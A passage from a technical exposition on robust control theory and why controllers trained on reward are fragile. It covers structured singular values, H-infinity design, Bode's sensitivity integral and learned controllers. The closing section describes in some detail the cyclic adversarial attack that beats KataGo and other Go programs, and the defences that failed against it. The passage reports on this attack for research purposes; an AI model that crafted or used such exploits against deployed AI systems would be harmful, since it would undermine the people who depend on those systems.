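μ(M) = 1 / min{ size of Δ : det(I − MΔ) = 0 }.

The margin is the inverse of the highest μ over all frequencies. For the satellite, the two input gains can vary independently between 0.905 and 1.105. If the two outputs can also have errors, the tolerance falls to about 5% either way.

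The answer depends heavily on the structure. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, demonstrates this with a loop that has two channels and whose steady-state response, as seen by the unknown block, is the matrix

T = [[1/2, 250], [0, 1/2]].

T amplifies a signal 250 times from the second channel to the first, but carries nothing from the first to the second. If each channel's error acts only within that channel, no signal can make a round trip between them, and each error can reach size 2 before the loop fails, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the error can also return some of the first channel's output to the second, a link of size 0.004 is enough to destabilise the loop, since 0.004 × 250 = 1.

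So μ is 1/2 for separate errors and about 250 for errors that can link the channels, although the controller and plant are the same. An engineer who checks one loop at a time will find the tolerance of 2, and so will one who calculates μ for a structure with no link between the channels. The result therefore depends on the engineer's judgement about which errors are physically possible.

Computing μ exactly is difficult for large problems, so software calculates an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from applying the small-gain theorem after a change of units. In Recht's example, if the engineer measures the second channel in units a thousand times smaller, the number 250 becomes 0.25. Errors that stay within a channel are ratios, so the new units do not affect them. The gain of the rescaled matrix is 0.64, and the small-gain theorem now allows errors of up to 1.56 instead of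 0.004. Even smaller units bring this limit as close to 2 as desired.

Finding the best units is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck at a false optimum. According to Safonov and Fan, the resulting upper bound is exact when there are at most three separate errors that can each alter both gain and phase. With more errors, or with uncertain real quantities such as a mass, the bound can be too pessimistic. The lower bound comes from a search for an actual destabilising error. In an example from NASA training material, μ peaks between a lower bound of 4 and an upper bound of 5, so the margin is between 0.2 and 0.25.

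The same calculation can test performance as well as stability. Doyle, Wall and Stein pointed out in 1982 that a performance requirement can be written as an extra, fictitious error block. If the loop stays stable with this block added, it meets the requirement for every permitted model error.

### H-infinity design and its price

H-infinity design computes a new controller, whereas the tools described so far test an existing one. The designer chooses which inputs to guard against and which outputs to keep small, and the method finds the controller with the lowest peak gain from those inputs to those outputs. Zames introduced the H-infinity formulation to control in 1981. It can also be interpreted as a game against an opponent who chooses the most damaging disturbance with limited energy. LQG minimises the average cost rather than guarding against this worst case.

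The difference shows up in the one-number loop when a disturbance w enters at each step, so that e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t) + w(t). The cost is the squared error plus the squared correction. The table gives the average cost per step when w is random with variance 1, and the worst case, which is the largest ratio of total cost to disturbance energy.

| Correction k | Average cost | Worst case | Plant gain m at which the loop stops being stable |
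|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (LQR) | 1.62 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 2.5 |
| 1 (H-infinity) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

The H-infinity controller cuts the worst case by 45% and raises the average cost by 24%. The compromise at k = 0.8 achieves about two-thirds of that reduction in the worst case and raises the average cost by 6%. Some robustness to disturbances can be gained here with only a small rise in average cost, because the average cost changes very little near its minimum.

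The last column shows the opposite result. The H-infinity controller tolerates a smaller rise in the plant's gain than LQR does, and a one-step delay puts it on the edge of instability, while the LQR loop remains stable. The H-infinity design guarded against the worst disturbance, but its specification did not include errors in the model. To guard against those, the designer has to separate the unknown part of the model into its own block and minimise the peak gain of the system connected to it. By the small-gain theorem, the lower that peak is, the larger the model error the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. An H-infinity controller can therefore be fragile for the same reason as Doyle's LQG controller if its design problem leaves out the relevant error.

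For larger plants, the performance given up for robustness depends on how well the controller can influence and observe the plant. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies controllers that face both random noise and a limited adversary. A smaller value of the parameter γ means more protection. As γ grows, the extra average cost compared with LQR falls in proportion to 1/γ⁴. The paper's upper bound on this extra cost is larger for plants where the control action has little influence on some part of the state (poor controllability).

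They also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random disturbances, LQR had the lowest cost, and the controller designed for both kinds of disturbance came close to it. When the disturbance also had a slowly varying average, that controller did better than both LQR and a pure H-infinity controller, and better than an older kind of compromise between the two.

A follow-up by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, also covers state estimation. Robustness also reduces performance more when the sensors give little information about some part of the state, and in the paper's experiments poor sensing and poor controllability each made the other's effect worse. These results are better for comparing plants than for predicting how much performance a particular design will lose. In the one-variable estimation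 example, the lower bound follows the true loss closely, but the upper bound is several orders of magnitude too high.

H-infinity design also treats the unknown block as having no structure. To account for structure, designers alternate between computing an H-infinity controller and finding the best units for the μ upper bound. Each step is reliable, but repeating the two does not always lead to the best controller.

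### When one controller can serve two plants

Sometimes the question is whether a controller designed for one plant will work on another. Comparing how the two plants behave without control can give the wrong answer. Take three plants, each under the simplest feedback, in which the control action equals the error:

- Plant A is 100/(2s + 1). After a constant push, its output rises to 100 times the push over several seconds and stays there.
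- Plant B is 100/(2s − 1). Without control it is unstable, and its output grows without limit.
- Plant C is 100/((2s + 1)(0.05s + 1)²). It is plant A with two small lags, which together delay the response by about a tenth of a second.

Without feedback, A and C look almost the same and B looks completely different. With feedback, A and B behave almost identically and correct an error within a small fraction of a second, but C is unstable.

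Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary proposed the gap metric around 1980 to measure how much a change in the plant matters for feedback. Teel and colleagues explain that each plant allows a certain set of input and output signals, and so does each controller. The loop is stable if and only if these two sets are far enough apart that a small disturbance cannot produce a large signal belonging to both. The gap metric measures how far the plant's set moves when the plant changes.

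A later version, Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap, is easy to calculate for plants with one input and one output. At each frequency, the distance between plants P₁ and P₂ is

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²) ).

The ν-gap is the largest of these values, provided that the two plants also pass a test that counts how often a related curve circles the origin. If they fail it, the ν-gap is 1. A controller C has a matching margin on the plant P₁, which is the smallest value over all frequencies of

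|1 + P₁C| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |C|²) ).

If the ν-gap is smaller than this margin, the controller stabilises both plants. The simple feedback on plant A has a margin of 0.71. The ν-gap from A to B is 0.02, so the controller is guaranteed to stabilise B. The ν-gap from A to C is 0.89, so there is no guarantee for C.

A large gap does not prove that a controller will fail. The numbers also depend on the units of the input and output, because changing units changes |P| and |C|. The engineer therefore has to choose units that make a signal of size 1 equally important at the plant's input and output.

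### Nonlinear blocks

The frequency-response calculations do not apply directly to a nonlinear block such as a neural network, because it does not turn a sine wave into a single sine wave of the same frequency. Analysis with integral quadratic constraints instead replaces the block with inequalities that its input and output always satisfy.

A common unit in neural networks, the rectified linear unit, outputs v = max(0, x) for an input x. Its output always lies between 0 and x, so

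v·(x − v) ≥ 0.

This inequality is quadratic in the signals, and it still holds when summed or integrated over time. Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer published a general theory and a catalogue of such constraints in 1997. Seiler lists entries for time delays, uncertain real parameters and several kinds of nonlinearity. The analyst writes down the constraints for every unknown or nonlinear block. A computer then searches for positive weights such that the weighted constraints and the equations of the linear part together rule out instability. This search is again a convex problem. A neural network needs at least one constraint for each unit, so the problem grows with the network.

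The result holds for every block that satisfies the chosen inequalities, so it is reliable. It is also often conservative, because the inequality above also holds for a unit that outputs half its input, or for one whose behaviour changes from moment to moment. If the computer finds no suitable weights, the loop may be unstable, or the inequalities may be too loose to prove it stable.

Seiler applies the method to a two-link robot arm following a planned movement. The calculation, which took 102 seconds, bounds how far the arm can end up from its target, given limits on the disturbances and on the model error at the second joint. The bound covers every disturbance and error within those limits, while random simulations give only examples of where the arm might end up. But it applies to a linear approximation of the arm around the planned path, so it does not cover large departures from that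 path.

Dissipativity, a concept that Jan Willems developed in the early 1970s, explains why these tests work. It assigns each block a storage function V, which is never negative and acts like stored energy. A block is dissipative if V never rises faster than a given supply rate, which depends on the block's input u and output y. A block with a gain of at most γ, for example, has a storage function that satisfies

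rate of change of V ≤ γ²u² − y².

Now connect two such blocks in a ring, so that each one's output is the other's input. For any positive number λ, the sum V₁ + λV₂ changes at a rate of at most

(γ₁² − λ)·y₂² + (λγ₂² − 1)·y₁².

Both terms are negative if λ lies between γ₁² and 1/γ₂². Such a λ exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ is below 1, which is the small-gain condition. Takaba and Willems describe dissipativity as the common basis of the small-gain theorem, integral quadratic constraints and a related test based on passivity.

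A block is passive if its supply rate is u·y, like an electrical circuit that can store or absorb energy but not generate it. The passivity theorem guarantees that two passive blocks in a negative feedback loop are stable if at least one of them also dissipates enough energy. It sets no limit on the product of their gains, so it can prove stability in loops where the small-gain theorem cannot. However, adding even a very short pure delay to a passive linear block makes it non-passive. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) point out that many stable loops meet the conditions of neither theorem. One common reason is that the plant is passive for slow signals and has a small gain only for fast ones.

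The table compares what each tool requires and what it leaves out.

| Tool | What the engineer supplies | What it gives | Computing cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain theorem | Known part of the loop and a bound on the error's size | A guarantee of stability | One peak gain | Stable loops that fail the test; errors above the bound |
| Sensitivity peak, disk margin | Loop response L | Tolerance of gain and phase errors together, and the worst combination | One peak gain | Errors in several channels at once |
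| Structured singular value | Known part of the loop and the places where errors enter | Bounds on the smallest destabilising error | A convex problem at each frequency | Links left out of the structure; narrow peaks between the frequencies checked |
| H-infinity design | Plant model, and the inputs and outputs to guard | A controller and its worst-case gain | Two matrix equations, much like LQG's, for each level tried | Any error or disturbance not in the specification |
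| Gap metric | Models of both plants and a controller | Whether the controller is sure to stabilise both | One peak over frequency for each pair | Pairs that work despite a large gap; effects of poorly chosen units |
| Integral quadratic constraints, dissipativity | Linear part of the loop and inequalities for every other block | A guarantee of stability or a bound on performance | One convex problem that grows quickly with the number of blocks | Stable loops for which the inequalities are too loose; behaviour outside the range where they hold |

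## Limits that no controller can remove

Doyle's LQG controller was fragile because of its design, since a PID controller on the same plant tolerates large changes in gain. With some plants, though, every controller has a small stability margin. How small depends on how fast the plant diverges without control, how long the controller's actions take to have an effect, and how much information the sensors provide. A better algorithm cannot remove this kind of fragility, so engineers have to change the sensors, the actuators or the plant itself.

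### Bode's sensitivity integral

Hendrik Bode, one of the founders of feedback theory, found that feedback cannot reduce the effect of disturbances at every frequency. His result concerns the sensitivity function S. A later version adds the plant's unstable poles, which are the rates at which it runs away by itself. If a deviation grows as e²ᵗ, for example, the plant has an unstable pole at 2. For every controller that stabilises the loop,

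∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles),

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. If a pole is complex, only its real part counts, and any unstable poles in the controller count too.

When the plant and controller are both stable, the right side is zero. Since ln|S| is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, the two have to balance. Halving disturbances over a band 1 radian per second wide requires doubling them over another band of the same width, or amplifying them by 7% over a band ten times as wide. When the plant is unstable, the right side is positive, so amplification outweighs reduction.

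This rule assumes that the loop response L eventually falls faster than 1/ω. LQR's falls only as 1/ω, so the rule doesn't apply and |S| can stay at or below 1 at every frequency. Real sensors and actuators add lags that make L fall faster, so real loops obey the rule.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. The dirt has to fit below a frequency limit that he called the available bandwidth, Ω. Some theorists had argued that a designer could spread it in a very thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein replied in the printed version (Stein, 2003) that this would require precise control of the loop's response at very high frequencies, where no physical system behaves predictably.

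If |S| has the same value M at all frequencies up to Ω and equals 1 beyond it, the integral gives

M = e^(πp/Ω)

for a plant with one unstable pole p. No controller can keep the peak below M. Doyle's plant has two unstable poles at 1, so with an available bandwidth of 20 radians per second M is about 1.4. The LQG controller with a 1% margin had a peak of at least 101, and nearly all of that came from the design.

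When a person balances a stick on their hand, the plant sets the limit. A stick with its mass at height ℓ has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. M is then 2.2 for a 1-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At 12, the loop is so close to instability that small imperfections in the person's reactions are enough to make the stick fall.

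### Two aircraft and a reactor

Grumman built the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, to be slightly unstable at supersonic speed, where instability improves efficiency. At subsonic speed it was much more unstable, with a pole at 6 per second. According to Stein, several teams using modern design software tried to meet the military requirement of a 45-degree phase margin, and argued about whose method was at fault. He estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the pilot needed good control up to 3 radians per second. With these figures, the integral gives a sensitivity peak of at least 1.75, and his best design with that sensitivity shape had a phase margin of 35 degrees. The aircraft flew only because its sponsors relaxed the requirement. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommended an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

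Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis at NASA with detailed linear models of the X-29. The integral held to every decimal place he reported. Stein had attributed the figure of 40 for available bandwidth to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate, but Grauer traced it to the actuators and to a part of the control law that compensates for their lag. Without that part, the figure would have been about 16, so a designer can move this limit to some extent. When Grauer applied the method to NASA's newer X-59, estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. He judged the method useful for insight but too imprecise for design.

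The integral also leaves out limits on the strength and speed of the controller's actions. Suppose the error in the one-number loop grows by half at each step without correction, and no correction can exceed 1. Even the strongest correction then leaves an error of 2 unchanged, since 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, and any larger error grows without limit. A controller with limited actuators can therefore stabilize an unstable plant only within a certain range of errors. The Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed in February 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

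Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules forbade sustained running in this range, but on the night of the accident the operators held the reactor there with most of the control rods withdrawn and automatic shutdown circuits disabled. When the power began to climb, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they had too little effect and moved too slowly. From the final rise, Stein estimated an unstable pole between 1.5 and 2 per second, about the same as for a 3-metre stick balanced upright. The main problem was that the controller had run out of corrective action, rather than the speed of the instability, since a person can easily balance such a stick. Stein took the facts from a seminar on the accident and warned that the control-theory account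 was his own simplification.

### A stick with its top hidden

The choice of measurement sets a separate limit. If a person balancing a stick looks at a point partway up, the stick can swing about that point while the point stays still. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses this example to explain an unstable zero, a rate of growth at which the plant can move without changing the sensor reading. As the person looks lower, the zero moves closer to the unstable pole and the fall becomes harder to see.

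The cost appears in the complementary sensitivity, T = 1 − S, which is the factor by which sensor noise reaches the plant's true output. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, let p and q be the factors by which the unstable pole and zero grow per step. Then

peak of |T| ≥ |pq − 1| / |p − q|.

The proof uses the values of T at two points, which are the same for every stabilising controller. T equals 1 at p, because the plant's own response is infinite there, and 0 at q, because no signal gets through to the sensor there. Dividing T by (z − q)/(qz − 1) removes the zero at q without changing the size of T at any real frequency. The quotient is stable, so it reaches its largest size at the real frequencies. The peak of T is therefore at least the quotient's value at p, which is (pq − 1)/(p − q).

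In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) applied this bound to a simulated 1-metre pole on a cart. The cart weighs 1 kilogram, the pole's 0.1-kilogram mass is all at its tip, and the controller acts 50 times a second. The system's unstable pole is p = 1.066, so a small lean grows by 6.6% per step. If the highest visible point is 0.9 metres up, q is 1.198 and the bound is 0.277/0.132, or about 2.1. At 0.7 metres, q falls to 1.114 and the bound rises to about 3.9.

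By the small-gain theorem, the peak of |T| also limits how much relative error in the plant model the loop can tolerate. With the visible point at 0.9 metres, no linear controller can tolerate every relative error of up to 48%. At 0.7 metres, this limit falls to 26%. It is zero at about 9 centimetres, where the visible point is the centre of mass of the cart and pole together. That point stays still as the pole begins to fall, so a camera that tracks only that point cannot detect the fall.

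### What learned controllers did on the hidden stick

The experiment by Xu and colleagues is dated as a test of algorithms, but it still clearly compares learned controllers with a calculated limit. They hid the top of the pole so that the highest visible point was at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres. The controller received either the exact position of that point or a neural network's estimate of it from depth or ordinary colour images. The estimates from colour images had about eight times the error of those from depth images.

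The researchers trained two families of controller. For the first, they used Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These controllers took the last 200 position readings as input and received one point of reward for each step the pole stayed up. For the second, the researchers fitted a linear model to recorded data and computed an H-infinity controller from it. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed up for 500 steps, or ten seconds. The table gives success rates for exact positions, depth images and colour images, in that order.

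| Highest visible point | Lower bound on peak noise amplification | Reinforcement learning | H-infinity on a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | no unstable zero | 100%, 100%, 58% | 76%, 66%, 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100%, 99%, 1% | 57%, 41%, 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100%, 69%, 0% | 26%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Both families got worse as the bound rose, and camera noise did more damage when more of the pole was hidden, as the bound predicts. But the bound did not predict where each controller would fail. With exact positions, and so no camera noise to amplify, reinforcement learning went from complete success at 0.8 metres to complete failure at 0.7, although the bound rose by only a third. Xu and colleagues suggest that on harder plants only a nearly optimal controller keeps the pole up long enough to earn a useful reward, so the algorithm has little to learn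 from.

The H-infinity controllers' lower scores do not show that reinforcement learning came closer to the theoretical limit. The controllers relied on a linear model that was accurate only when the pole was nearly upright, so they usually either balanced it perfectly or failed almost at once, depending on how far it leaned at the start. Xu and colleagues also tuned them with the whole pole visible and kept that tuning for the harder cases. The H-infinity controllers' performance levelled off after a few hundred measurements, whereas each reinforcement learning agent needed more than 500,000 and took longer to train as the visible point moved down the pole.

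### Why such plants are also hard to learn

A controller can perform poorly because the plant is hard to control or because the algorithm is bad, and the user can't tell which from the result alone. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained controllers on a two-variable plant that could be made nearly uncontrollable. With enough data, the controllers approached the lowest possible cost, but that cost was about ten times higher on a hard version of the plant than on an easy one. A user who didn't know the optimum might have kept trying to improve an algorithm that was already close to it.

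With little data, the error was in the opposite direction. Bernat and colleagues fitted a model, computed a controller from it and then estimated the controller's cost on that same model. Some estimates were lower than the true optimal cost, which no controller can beat, and many of the controllers with those estimates were unstable on the real plant. Early in training, the controllers with the lowest estimated costs performed worst.

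Learning directly from trial runs has a related problem. A policy-gradient method estimates how small changes to the controller would affect the cost, then adjusts the controller in the direction that lowers the cost. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, proved that any such estimate becomes arbitrarily noisy as the controller's influence over an unstable variable shrinks. Averaging over more runs reduces the error only at the usual rate, so halving it takes four times the data. They also constructed stable plants for which the error grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

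Even a plant that is easy to model can be hard to learn to stabilise. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, studied a chain of variables in which the control action reaches the one unstable variable through all the others and weakens at each link. They compared two plants that differ only in whether the action also has a tiny direct effect on the unstable variable. Data from the two look almost the same, but no single controller that uses a fixed weighted sum of the state variables stabilises both, so the learner needs enough data to tell them apart. If the unstable variable doubles at every step and each link passes on a quarter of the signal, each added variable multiplies the minimum amount of data by four, and ten multiply it by about a million.

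This result covers only controllers that act on the present state. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) examines controllers with memory. For two plants of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), a controller without memory can stabilise both only if their values of a differ by less than 2. Remembering one previous state raises that limit to 4. A controller with enough memory can also stabilise both of the 2023 chains, though the proof does not specify how much is enough. The exponential cost was therefore due partly to the type of controller, and one should check which controllers a "fundamental" limit covers before attributing it to the plant.

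If the same action pushes two otherwise identical unstable plants in opposite directions, no single linear controller can stabilise both, however much memory it has. A nonlinear controller could test which way an action pushes the plant and then choose the right direction, but the plant keeps diverging during the test. In her May 2026 plenary lecture, *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Necmiye Ozay, a co-author of both studies, said that understanding of such limits lags behind progress in learning methods.

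Large plants are not always this hard. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, give a method whose data needs depend on the number of unstable modes (independent patterns of growth), not on the total number of state variables. It waits for the stable part of the response to die away, estimates only what is still growing, and treats everything else as model error in a robust design. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) presents a method that also learns a controller for the unstable part alone. For a plant with 1,000 state variables, two unstable modes and one input, this second method needs on the order of a thousand measurements where earlier methods needed a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

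Zhang and colleagues' method works only if the neglected stable part of the system is small enough to pass a small-gain test. Long chains like those studied in 2023 fail this test because a controller needs very large gains to influence an unstable variable through so many weak links. The number of unstable modes is therefore a good guide to how much data a learner needs when the controller can strongly influence those modes and the sensors measure them clearly.

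### Agents with a partial or delayed view

Delay and a partial view multiply each other's effects. For a loop with delay τ that acts continuously, Leong and Doyle show that

peak of |T| ≥ e^(pτ) × |q + p| / |q − p|,

where p and q are now rates per second. If there is no unstable zero, the second factor is 1. A person's delay in balancing a stick is about 0.3 seconds. For a light stick with its mass 1 metre up, noise amplification is then at least 2.6 if the person looks at the top, and 8.8 if the person looks at a point 0.7 metres up.

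The first factor is how much an uncorrected deviation grows during the delay. Suppose an AI agent manages a backlog that doubles every six hours when nobody intervenes, and its reports are a day old. If the backlog behaved like a linear plant, errors in those reports would, at some frequency, cause deviations in the backlog at least 16 times as large. The agent also could not withstand every possible 6% error in its model of how the backlog responds. A more capable AI model would face the same limits with the same reports. Fresher reports, a second measurement or a slower-growing backlog would relax them. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on learning LQG controllers. They find that the way engineers design the system affects how much data a learner needs, and that reinforcement learning research often neglects this design step.

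A cautious agent can always do less if the process settles by itself, but an unstable process diverges when the agent stops acting.

Replacing a linear controller with a neural network does not avoid the limit on noise amplification. Xu and colleagues point out that similar bounds hold for nonlinear controllers that change over time, provided that the plant is linear. The bounds therefore depend on the plant staying close to its linear model. Limited actuators can make a real loop fail sooner than the formulas predict, as they did at Chernobyl. Runaway growth in a market or an organisation also slows eventually, when money or people run out, so the formulas apply only to the early stage, when growth is roughly exponential. Even then, using them requires measuring the growth rate, the delay and what the agent cannot see. This is practical for a backlog, since ordinary records can supply the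 growth rate and the delay. A person's trust or an institution's habits may have no stable growth rate to measure, in which case the bound is only an analogy.

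## Policies trained on reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Nobody has to write equations for the plant, but the simulator or machine the policy trained on still serves as its nominal model. LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is minus the cost. A learner that does well on Doyle's plant should therefore end up close to Doyle's controller and have a similarly tiny margin.

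### Gradient search on Doyle's plant

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tested this on a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant, with ten control actions a second and both q and σ equal to 1,000. The optimal LQG controller has a cost of 137,300. It keeps the loop stable only while the plant's gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times nominal, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

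They then treated the plant as unknown and searched for a policy with two memory variables and four adjustable numbers. They started from 30,000 random points, took 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the best result. That policy had a cost of 148,800, which is 8.3% above the optimum. Its loop is stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, with a phase margin of 0.33 degrees.

The learned policy tolerates about 15 times as large a rise in gain as the optimal controller, but only because the search stopped before reaching the optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the reward and its gradient exactly, whereas a practical algorithm would estimate them from noisy trial runs. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about learning from limited data. It rules out sampling noise as the cause of the fragility, since the reward itself favours fragile policies on this plant.

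In their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the reward was a poor guide to the margin. The best policy from each of 25 searches had a cost between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, but the gain increase covered by the disk margin ranged from 1.3% to 31%. Some of these policies were fragile even though the search could not have found the optimal controller, which has more memory variables than they did.

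Short training runs can also hide instability. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on Doyle's plant in runs of 100 seconds, adding each network's output to that of a stable but poorly tuned LQG controller. At two stages of training, they found policies that beat the original controller over 100 seconds but became unstable in longer tests. The instability grew too slowly to reduce the reward much before a training run ended.

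To make the policy more robust, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied its action by a random factor during training. They drew the factor from between 1 − b and 1 + b, and ran the search 20 times at each of five values of b from 0 to 0.4. On both plants, as b rose, the disk margin grew and performance worsened. The trainer can therefore use b to choose how much performance to give up for robustness.

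The repair works because an unstable loop has infinite average cost over an endless run. If a policy's cost stays finite when averaged over all factors between 0.9 and 1.1, the loop must be stable for almost all of them. That range includes a 10% rise, more than a hundred times the 0.07% rise that the optimal controller tolerates. The argument is weaker for short runs, because a slow instability adds little to the average. Stronger random disturbances can't replace this averaging, because they shrink the margin on Doyle's plant.

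### Chaotic motion in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two nearly identical runs of a trained policy drift apart. They trained three algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. The easiest was moving a point to a target, and the hardest involved a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. They then shifted the starting state by 0.0001 units and tracked the gap between the two runs for 1,000 steps.

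The Lyapunov exponent is the average growth per step in the logarithm of such a gap. A system has one exponent for each of its state variables. If the largest exponent is negative, nearby runs converge. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby runs separate quickly but stay within a bounded region, which is called chaos. If the sum is also positive, the system is unstable.

Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 produced stable motion on the three simple tasks, while Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic motion. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the four walker and cheetah tasks. Without control, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, so Young and Pugeault concluded that the policies had introduced the sensitivity. The comparison is weaker evidence for the walker, which collapses without control.

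A walker whose motion is chaotic can still keep walking, even though no two of its runs match step for step. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's movements diverged but stayed in a region of high reward, and its rewards converged. On the harder tasks, the rewards diverged too. In one walking task, changes of less than a thousandth of a degree in the starting angle of the torso led to very different total rewards, although the policy did well on average. Young and Pugeault then added a penalty for diverging motion to Dreamer V3's training, which reduced the chaos and made the policy more resistant to sensor noise.

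The exponent also cannot replace a stability margin, because it describes only the plant it was measured on, and finding a margin requires changing the plant. In the one-number loop, the exponent equals ln|1 − km|. On the nominal model, it is −0.105 for both k = 0.1 and k = 1.9, although the first loop has a far larger margin.

### Controllers built for speed

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models, working as coding agents, to write controllers for simulated plants. The agents had an hour for each and could not use neural networks. Some tasks required a robot to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the reward of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The agents met this target in one of nine sessions for a one-legged hopper, and in three of nine each for a walker and a humanoid.

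Wei and colleagues then ran the successful controllers on altered robots. They made the torso 20% heavier, cut friction by 30%, weakened the motors by 20%, or raised gravity by 10%. They also pushed the humanoid with a force of 75 newtons. The table gives the percentage of 16 trials in which the robot stayed upright and moved forward.

| Controller | Reward | Unchanged | Heavy torso | Low friction | Weak motors | High gravity | Push |
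|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, built for speed | 3,450 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Walker, built for speed | 5,265 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Walker, older and slower design | 3,254 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Humanoid, built for speed | 6,315 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid, built for speed and robustness | 6,027 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

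The agents wrote these controllers as code, often tuning the numbers by automatic search, so the results show what happens when anyone selects a controller on reward alone. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on the unchanged robots also had trouble with the changes. The hopper's policy never kept it upright under two of the four changes, and the humanoid's policy kept it upright in only 62.5% of trials with weak motors.

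The humanoid's robust controller, in the last row, earned only 5% less reward than the fast one above it, and more than the reinforcement learning policy's 5,579. Only two of nine sessions produced such a controller, and they did so when the task explicitly required robustness. The walker's robust design, by contrast, earned 38% less reward than its fast design.

These changes of 10% to 30% are much larger than the error that destabilises Doyle's controller, so the experiment shows that the controllers were not robust to moderate changes but does not establish their margins. Small tests can also mislead. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller had a pass rate of at least 90% in the agent's last check on five practice trials but fell short on the 40 trials used for grading. Passing all five trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

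### Go programs that lose to weak players

In a game, the opponent corresponds to the plant in a control problem. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, so its nominal model of the opponent is a copy of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They lose even to amateurs, yet one of them won 97% of its games against a KataGo network from 2022 that played far above human level.

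Its method, now called the cyclic attack, is to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo misjudges the safety of such groups and responds too late. The attack can succeed even when KataGo examines ten million positions per move. A human expert learned to carry it out without a computer. According to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and other strong programs.

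Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variant of the same strategy. Another cyclic attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had been trained on newer examples, even when the network examined 65,536 positions per move.

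For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final network beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the network, won 81% of its games when the network examined 512 positions per move. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Cyclic attacks also beat the transformer, so the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose opponents all play the way it does may never explore positions that expose its errors.

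The defences made the final network harder to attack than the undefended one when it searched deeply. But when the final network examined only 256 positions per move, the new attacker learned to beat it sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. The results come from 2024 networks, so the win rates may not hold for current versions of KataGo.

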